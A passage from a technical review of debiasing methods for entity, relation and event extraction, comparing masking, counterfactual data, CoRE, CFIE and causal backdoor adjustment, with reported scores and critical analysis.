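*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a way to write counterfactual examples for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method finds the two-word phrases most strongly linked to a label, then uses a language model to write new examples that keep the phrase but have a different label. Several other models check the label and whether the text sounds natural. The aim is for each phrase to occur about equally often with two conflicting labels.

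For entity recognition, the writer could use the table of names and labels to request sentences in which "Chinese" clearly means the language. People should then label each sentence with the name hidden, to confirm that the context determines the type. Without this check, the new data could train the model to rely less on names even in sentences such as "James won the league", where the name is needed to determine the type.

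Equal counts would require 548 new sentences for "Chinese" but only 11 for "Gardens". Equal counts may not be the right target, because they would also remove a useful default for unclear sentences. The writer should also produce some sentences with the usual label in the same way, because otherwise the style of the generated text could become a new shortcut to the rarer label.

### What hiding every name costs

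Ghaddar and colleagues' masking method keeps the original sentences in the training data. Hiding every name is riskier, especially when the label depends heavily on the name.

Hiding names can leave performance almost undiminished when the task is not about the name. In *Masking Actor Information Leads to Fairer Political Claims Detection*, Dayanik and Padó (2020) trained BERT to find sentences in German newspapers in which someone calls for or rejects a future action. The model found 78.0% of the claims by people or groups with more than three claims in the data, but only 74.5% of claims by those with one. After the researchers replaced personal names and pronouns with a placeholder, these figures were 77.2% and 81.4%. The improvement for rare speakers comes from only about eight of 122 claims, but masking also produced a smaller improvement on articles about a different political debate.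 Giving rare speakers more weight in training, instead of masking names, lowered their figure to 72.1%.

In relation extraction, names provide more of the evidence. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, point out that a model can't tell "born in city" from "born in country" if it knows only that the hidden name is a location. Instead of hiding the name, they replace the vector of each word in it with a random point among the vectors of similar words during training. At prediction, they use the centre of that region. For "Bill Gates", whose neighbours include Steve Jobs, this should preserve that he is a person but obscure his link to Microsoft.

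In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) add noise to each name's vector, then average the noisy vector with the original. The model learns how much noise to add for each name. They compared the methods on TACRED and on BioRED, a biomedical dataset, using the LUKE model. The table gives F1 on the ordinary test sets and on versions with new names.

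| Training method | TACRED | TACRED, new names | BioRED | BioRED, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.1 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Names hidden | 63.6 | 61.7 | 53.2 | 40.2 |
| Names swapped within type | 66.6 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 46.7 |
| Names blurred | 68.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| Learned noise | 70.4 | 66.5 | 61.2 | 58.7 |

Hiding names lowered the score by 7.5 points on the ordinary TACRED test and did not help with new names. The 13-point drop on BioRED is odd, because a model trained and tested with names hidden should score about the same when only the names change. Either the names were visible at test time or the altered test set differs in other ways.

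The evidence on swapping names is mixed. With RoBERTa, Wang and colleagues found that it raised F1 on new names from 62.3 to 65.8, while Mensah and colleagues found almost no change (61.5 to 61.2). Learned noise did well in both tests with LUKE, but with RoBERTa its scores on new names were no better than those from blurring in either dataset.

Hiding words can also help event classifiers. *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (2025) identifies misleading words in social media posts about disasters and randomly hides them. This method is more limited for event detectors, because the trigger is often the main evidence that an event occurred.

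### Replacing events with letters

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) applies the same idea to language models that answer reasoning questions. GPT-4o-mini replaces the events or things in a question with symbols, so "every tabby is a cat" might become "every F is a K". The method assigns the letters at random and fine-tunes a model on the converted questions. It converts new questions the same way before the model answers them.

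When Gui and Ji always used the letters in alphabetical order instead of assigning them at random, the model learned faster but ended up less accurate, probably because it could link particular letters to answers.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on two datasets. PrOntoQA asks whether a statement follows from a list of facts, and CLadder asks questions about cause and probability. The table gives accuracy on PrOntoQA when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. The tests used familiar facts, facts altered to contradict common knowledge, and invented words.

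| Training data | Method | Familiar | Contradictory | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | Ordinary | 99.8 | 61.5 | 71.3 |
| 100 examples | Letters | 89.0 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| 90% of the data | Ordinary | 100.0 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| 90% of the data | Letters | 99.3 | 91.5 | 95.5 |

Adding more ordinary training data did not correct the errors on contradictory facts, but replacing the words with letters did. Gui and Ji say that performance on familiar facts drops by no more than 3%, but with 100 examples it dropped by almost 11 points.

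On CLadder, with 100 examples and written reasoning, training with the letters raised accuracy from 68.0 to 76.0 on familiar questions and from 68.9 to 78.0 on contradictory ones. With 90% of the data, ordinary training was slightly more accurate on both.

These tasks suit the method because the answer depends only on the logical structure of the question. Gui and Ji acknowledge that the method may remove useful cues in tasks that depend on understanding the text. In entity recognition, it would turn "James won the league" into "A won the league", and the model could not tell whether "A" was a person or a team.

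## Subtracting the name's contribution at prediction

Another kind of correction adjusts the classifier's scores when it labels a sentence, without changing the training data. It runs the classifier a second time with some words hidden, estimates how much the name contributed to the original scores, and subtracts that amount.

Researchers usually justify this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. They use the graph to choose what to hide and what to subtract, but their choices conflict across published methods.

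### Interventions and total direct effect

An intervention sets one variable by hand and removes the arrows that point to it, so its value no longer depends on its usual causes. The notation $do(X=x^*)$ means setting $X$ to $x^*$. With a classifier, this is easy because we can hide some words and run the network again.

The total direct effect is the difference between the scores for the real input, $Y_x$, and the scores after the intervention, $Y_{x^*}$, with everything else kept at its original value:

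$$\text{TDE}=Y_x-Y_{x^*}$$

The log-odds formula from earlier shows what such a subtraction can achieve. It adds a class term, a name term and a context term. A classifier that sees only the name can estimate the first two, so subtracting a share $\lambda$ of its log-odds leaves

$$(1-\lambda)(\text{class term}+\text{name term})+\text{context term}$$

Suppose the name "Gardens" favours location over organisation by 6.5 to 1, and its context favours organisation over location by 10 to 1. Suppose "James" favours person over team by 9 to 1, and the context "won the league" fits both equally well. The table gives the probability of the correct label.

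| Share subtracted, $\lambda$ | "Gardens" as an organisation | "James" as a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

Subtracting the name's contribution helps when the context determines the label, but hurts when only the name determines it. With $\lambda>1$, a name lowers the score of its usual label. Logit adjustment, by comparison, removes only the class term.

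### CoRE: subtracting a prediction from the names alone

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, apply this idea to relations with a method called CoRE. In their graph, the text determines which names it contains, and the text and the names together determine the predicted relation. The method needs no retraining. It combines three predictions from the same model:

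$$Y_{\text{final}}=Y_x-\lambda_1Y_{\bar x,e}-\lambda_2Y_{\bar x}$$

Here $Y_x$ comes from the whole sentence, $Y_{\bar x,e}$ from the two names with all other words hidden, and $Y_{\bar x}$ from an input with everything hidden. The last reflects the model's general preference for some relations. The researchers choose the two weights by trying values from −2 to 2 on validation data. A negative weight would add its prediction instead of subtracting it.

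In one test sentence, ShopperTrak estimates foot traffic in the U.S. The relation model IRE predicted that the company is headquartered in the U.S., and it made the same prediction when given only the names. With CoRE, it correctly predicted no relation.

On the ordinary TACRED test, CoRE raised LUKE's macro F1 from 58.8 to 61.7 and IRE's from 63.1 to 64.4. LUKE scored 59.5 when CoRE was used without its name-only term, so most of LUKE's gain came from that term.

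Wang and colleagues also built a harder test set by keeping only the sentences for which the name-only prediction was wrong. Subtracting the name's contribution raised LUKE's macro F1 on these sentences from 51.9 to 69.3 and IRE's from 56.4 to 73.6. Training with the names hidden raised the scores to only 54.5 and 57.3.

This test favours CoRE because it leaves out every sentence for which the names suggest the right relation. The name-only guess is always wrong on the remaining hard sentences, so lowering its score can't remove a correct answer. With CoRE, both models scored higher on these sentences than on the full test set. The correction may therefore do harm when the names suggest the right relation, although the mix of relations also differs between the two sets. Scores on the discarded sentences would show whether it does.

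### Conflicting results with new names

Replacing the names is a more independent test. Two studies did this using versions of ENTRED, the TACRED test set with new names, and their findings about CoRE conflict.

| Study | Model | F1 without CoRE | F1 with CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* | LUKE | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* | IRE | 49.3 | 64.2 |
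| *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* | RoBERTa | 62.3 | 61.2 |

Entity types may explain part of the difference. Where types are available, CoRE also rules out relations that do not fit them. In the first study, Wang and colleagues raised LUKE's score to 61.2 without any subtraction by marking the names in its input with their types. This was almost as high as its score with CoRE. In the second, Wang and colleagues chose an input format that limits explicit type information, and CoRE did not help.

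Entity types can't explain the whole gain, because IRE's input already included them and IRE still gained 15 points. But the types might have helped IRE more once CoRE used them to exclude relations. Testing the exclusion with both weights at zero would show how much of the gain comes from it.

### How CFIE combines its predictions

Counterfactual information extraction (CFIE), the method of Nan and colleagues, covers entities, events and relations. It is more complicated than CoRE because it also changes the network and its training. It works in four steps:

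1. **Train.** The network has a vector for the sentence, a vector for the span it must label, and vectors for features such as parts of speech and entity types. Each has its own linear layer, and the network adds the resulting scores. Training minimises the loss of the total plus a separate loss for each source, so that no single source dominates.
2. **Predict.** The network scores the labels from the full sentence.
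3. **Hide words and predict again.** The method hides either the entity or the words next to it in the dependency tree, which links each word to the words it depends on grammatically. It recomputes the span's vector from the masked sentence but keeps the original sentence vector and features.
4. **Combine.** The final scores are

$$Y_x-\alpha Y_{x^*}+\beta WH_{x^*}$$

where $H_{x^*}$ is the span's vector from the masked sentence and $W$ is the span's linear layer. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much of the second prediction to subtract, and $\beta$ how much of the span's own evidence to add back.

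When the method hides the context, the second prediction depends mostly on the name or trigger, so subtracting that prediction reduces their influence. Hiding the name instead makes the name more influential, because the subtracted prediction then depends mostly on the context.

Nan and colleagues give the example "The program was killed", in which "killed" should be labeled Quit. The table works through it with invented scores. In the full sentence, the span contributes 2.0 to Die and 1.8 to Quit, and the other sources contribute 1.0 to Die and 0.4 to Quit.

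| Quantity | Die | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence, $Y_x$ | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| "Program" hidden, $Y_{x^*}$ | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Difference, with $\alpha=1$ | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Span's own score, "program" hidden, $WH_{x^*}$ | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Final score with $\beta=0.5$ | 1.05 | 1.55 |
| Final score with $\beta=1.2$ | 2.38 | 1.90 |

Hiding "program" barely changes the score for Die but greatly lowers the score for Quit. The difference between the two predictions therefore favours Quit, the correct label. Adding back some of the trigger's evidence keeps this answer if $\beta$ is 0.5, but brings the error back if $\beta$ is 1.2. With these scores, the answer changes when $\beta$ is about 0.86.

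### Does CFIE subtract anything?

Nan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for entities and events. The sentence vector and the features then contribute equally to $Y_x$ and $Y_{x^*}$, so they cancel, and the formula reduces to

$$W\left[H_x+(\beta-1)H_{x^*}\right]$$

When $\beta$ is below 1, the method subtracts part of the masked evidence. When $\beta$ is exactly 1, it uses only the span's ordinary score. When $\beta$ is above 1, it adds masked evidence.

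On ATIS, a dataset of air travel queries, F1 rose steeply as $\beta$ increased from 0, peaked at $\beta = 1.2$ and then declined slowly. At that peak, the formula adds a fifth of the masked evidence. Nan and colleagues take the curve as a sign that the name matters more than the context in entity recognition. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in the formula also gradually undoes the subtraction, so the curve is evidence against subtracting on ATIS.

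The calculation applies to the version of the network that adds its scores. Nan and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies the span's scores by a gate, in which the terms do not cancel exactly.

For relations, CFIE sets $\alpha$ to 0, so it subtracts nothing. It still had the best macro F1 on the rare relations in NYT24, with 68.6 against 57.1 for SGG-TDE, an earlier method that uses the plain total direct effect. Focal loss did better than CFIE over all relations (65.5 against 63.6).

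Subtraction alone did poorly on rare event types. With an LSTM encoder, SGG-TDE had a macro F1 of 33.9 on ACE 2005 and 36.2 on MAVEN, lower than the plain BiLSTM on both datasets. CFIE scored 49.7 and 57.4, about two points higher than classifier retraining.

### What CFIE gains on rare classes

With BERT as the encoder, CFIE improved macro F1 on the rare classes of all four entity and event datasets:

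| Dataset | Rare classes, BERT | Rare classes, CFIE | Frequent classes, BERT | Frequent classes, CFIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005 | 48.9 | 63.2 | 76.8 | 80.7 |
| ATIS | 65.9 | 71.2 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| OntoNotes | 76.5 | 79.1 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| MAVEN | 61.8 | 62.7 | 89.4 | 89.4 |

The gain on ACE 2005 is large, but it may not come from the correction at prediction. CFIE also uses dependency trees, parts of speech and entity types, which an ordinary BERT classifier does not receive as separate inputs. Removing the entity types lowered the scores on ACE 2005 considerably, especially for rare events. This is unsurprising, because knowing that a sentence mentions a person or a weapon helps identify an event.

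Nan and colleagues tested the role of syntax on ACE 2005 with three reduced versions of their method. One used dependency trees only to choose which words to hide, another used them only in training, and the third did not use them at all. All three did worse than the full method, both on rare types and overall. Syntax therefore seems to help in both stages, but these comparisons do not isolate the effect of subtraction. That would require comparing the same trained CFIE network's scores with and without the last two steps.

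With GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, results on the rare OntoNotes types were mixed. Mean recall rose from 67.5 with a plain BiLSTM to 76.7 with CFIE, but macro F1 fell from 69.9 to 68.9. CFIE found more names of the rare types but also applied those labels wrongly more often.

The paper reports no test with altered names. Such a test could show whether CFIE relies on names less. CFIE predicted the label "language" with a probability of 35% in the sentence about "chinese characters", which the older recogniser got wrong, but this is one selected example.

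The CoRE study tested this more directly for relations. On its hard sentences, where the names suggest the wrong relation, CFIE raised LUKE's macro F1 only from 51.9 to 52.1 and IRE's from 56.4 to 57.1. Wang and colleagues note that CFIE strengthens the effect of names instead of reducing it, which fits the choice of $\alpha=0$.

### An unsuccessful reimplementation

In *Shorten the Long Tail for Rare Entity and Event Extraction*, Yu and Ji (2023) rebuilt CFIE for event detection and got worse results than with an ordinary classifier. Macro F1 fell from 60.4 to 50.6 on ACE 2005 and from 60.1 to 56.3 on MAVEN. On MAVEN, macro recall rose from 61.1 to 66.5 but macro precision fell from 61.9 to 50.9, so the model again overused some labels.

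This does not refute the original results, because Yu and Ji divided the data differently and say that the original paper and its code lacked some of the details they needed. They did not rebuild the entity version because of these missing details. But the gap between a large gain and a large loss on ACE 2005 suggests that the method depends heavily on implementation choices.

They also question whether removing a false association is enough. Suppose a detector has seen the event type Acquit only with the word "acquit". Even if it hardly relies on misleading words, it may miss the event in "The adjudicator allowed the criminal to walk free" because it has never learned that "walk free" can express an acquittal.

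Their own method mixes a rare word's vector with the average vectors of the event types that the context suggests. This makes an unfamiliar trigger look more like the ones in the training data. Macro F1 rose from 60.4 to 62.4 on ACE 2005 and from 60.1 to 61.2 on MAVEN. Without the mixing at prediction, the ACE 2005 score was still 61.9, so most of the gain on that dataset came from the extra training of the classifier.

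### Backdoor adjustment for triggers

*Honey or Poison?*, the study of the "trigger curse", makes its correction during training. In its graph, the trigger affects both the context and the prediction, which makes it a confounder: a common cause that can create an association between two other variables. Backdoor adjustment removes the confounder's influence by averaging over its values:

$$P(Y\mid do(C=c))=\sum_t P(Y\mid c,t)\,P(t)$$

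An ordinary prediction from the context would use $P(t\mid c)$, the frequency of each trigger in that context, instead of $P(t)$. Suppose the probability of Attack is 0.9 when the trigger is "war" and 0.4 when it is another word. If "war" makes up 80% of the triggers in this context but only 30% overall, the ordinary prediction is 0.80 and the adjusted prediction is 0.55.

In the experiments, the model has five labelled examples of each new event type. The method hides the trigger in each one and uses BERT to predict words that fit the gap. The original trigger keeps a fixed share of the weight, and the predicted words divide the rest according to BERT's scores. The method then averages the vectors of the resulting sentences and compares the average with the new sentence.

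The study tested this with a prototypical network, which compares a new sentence with the average vector of the labelled examples, and a relation network, which learns how to compare them. In the table, KBP17 is another event dataset and the scores are micro F1.

| Dataset | Prototypical network | With adjustment | Relation network | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005 | 67.3 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
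| MAVEN | 44.5 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| KBP17 | 67.3 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 72.0 |

The gains were large for the prototypical network and small for the relation network. The ACE 2005 test set has only 149 events across ten types, but each score is an average over five training runs.

The adjusted prototypical network also did well on the study's ambiguity test. After an example in which "run" meant standing for office, it did not detect a nomination in a sentence about someone who would "run the PLO".

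Averaging the vectors of sentences with substitute triggers has much the same effect on a prototypical network as adding those sentences to its labelled examples. These gains may therefore come simply from giving the network more examples of how each event can be expressed, whatever the causal structure of the data. The substitutes can also be wrong, since a word that fits the gap may not express the same event.

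### The graphs disagree

The methods place the name or trigger in different positions in their graphs, and so they correct for different things.

| Method | Assumption about the cause of the problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| CoRE | The text affects the prediction both directly and through the names | Subtract a prediction from the names alone |
| CFIE | The sentence, the span and linguistic features each affect the prediction | Subtract a prediction from masked text, then add back the span's evidence |
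| *Honey or Poison?* | The trigger affects both the context and the prediction | Average over possible triggers |
| Yu and Ji | The type suggested by the context is the confounder | Mix in average vectors of the suggested types |

The data can't decide between some of these graphs. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang and colleagues point out that an arrow from the text $X$ to the names $E$ fits any dataset exactly as well as an arrow from the names to the text:

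$$P(X)P(E\mid X)P(Y\mid X,E)=P(E)P(X\mid E)P(Y\mid X,E)$$

Both sides equal the joint probability of the text, names and label. A writer may choose the names first and then the words, or the reverse, and we cannot tell which from the finished sentences. Good results from one method are therefore weak evidence that its graph is right. Yu and Ji developed their method for another reason and later found they could describe it as a backdoor adjustment.

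The graphs for CoRE and CFIE mostly describe how the network computes its answer. Researchers can check this description by hiding words and watching the scores change, but that doesn't show whether a name's influence is legitimate. The arrow from "James" to person looks the same as the arrow from "Obama" to person. CFIE's graph also has no variable for how the examples were chosen, although Nan and colleagues blame selection bias for the false links.

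Researchers can also use a graph to make a testable prediction. In *Causal Intervention-based Prompt Debiasing for Event Argument Extraction*, Lin, Zhou and Chen (2022) study programs that find the participants in an event using a written description of it. They argue that annotation guidelines shape both the labelled sentences and the descriptions, so a model learns to match grammatical positions. For example, given the description "employee started working at", a model wrongly chose "They" as the employee in "They hired Heede", because "employee" and "They" are both subjects.

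Averaging over several automatically written descriptions raised F1 from 49.5 to 50.2 on RAMS and from 63.4 to 65.5 on WikiEvents, another event dataset. The researchers left ACE 2005 out of this experiment because its descriptions do not come from its annotation guidelines, so their graph implies no confounding there. Including it would have been a useful check, because the explanation would probably be wrong if the correction had helped just as much there.

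### Changing the input instead of the scores

The prediction that CoRE subtracts may be a poor estimate of the names' influence, because the model makes it from two names with no sentence around them, an input unlike anything in its training data. Wang and colleagues raise this objection and correct the input instead. Their method, which blurs a name's vector, scored 68.0 on new names with RoBERTa, compared with 61.2 for CoRE.

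They also adapted the idea to prompted models whose scores users can't see or reliably interpret. Their prompt replaces each name with a placeholder and defines the placeholder with a list of the original name and a few similar ones that the model suggests. Given "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", GPT-3.5 first described Gates's relation to Microsoft as "founder". It correctly answered "visitor" when one placeholder stood for Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs and another stood for Google, Microsoft or Meta.

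In relation extraction, this reduced the share of answers that came from the model's memory instead of the text by up to 17.6 percentage points. Defining the placeholders in the prompt matters, because models often failed to answer when they were undefined.

The technique is less suitable for entity types. The names most similar to "Obama" are probably those of other politicians, so a placeholder defined by them would hide which person the name usually refers to but still suggest a person. The recogniser's error in the sentence about Fukui Prefecture is that it labels the name as a person.
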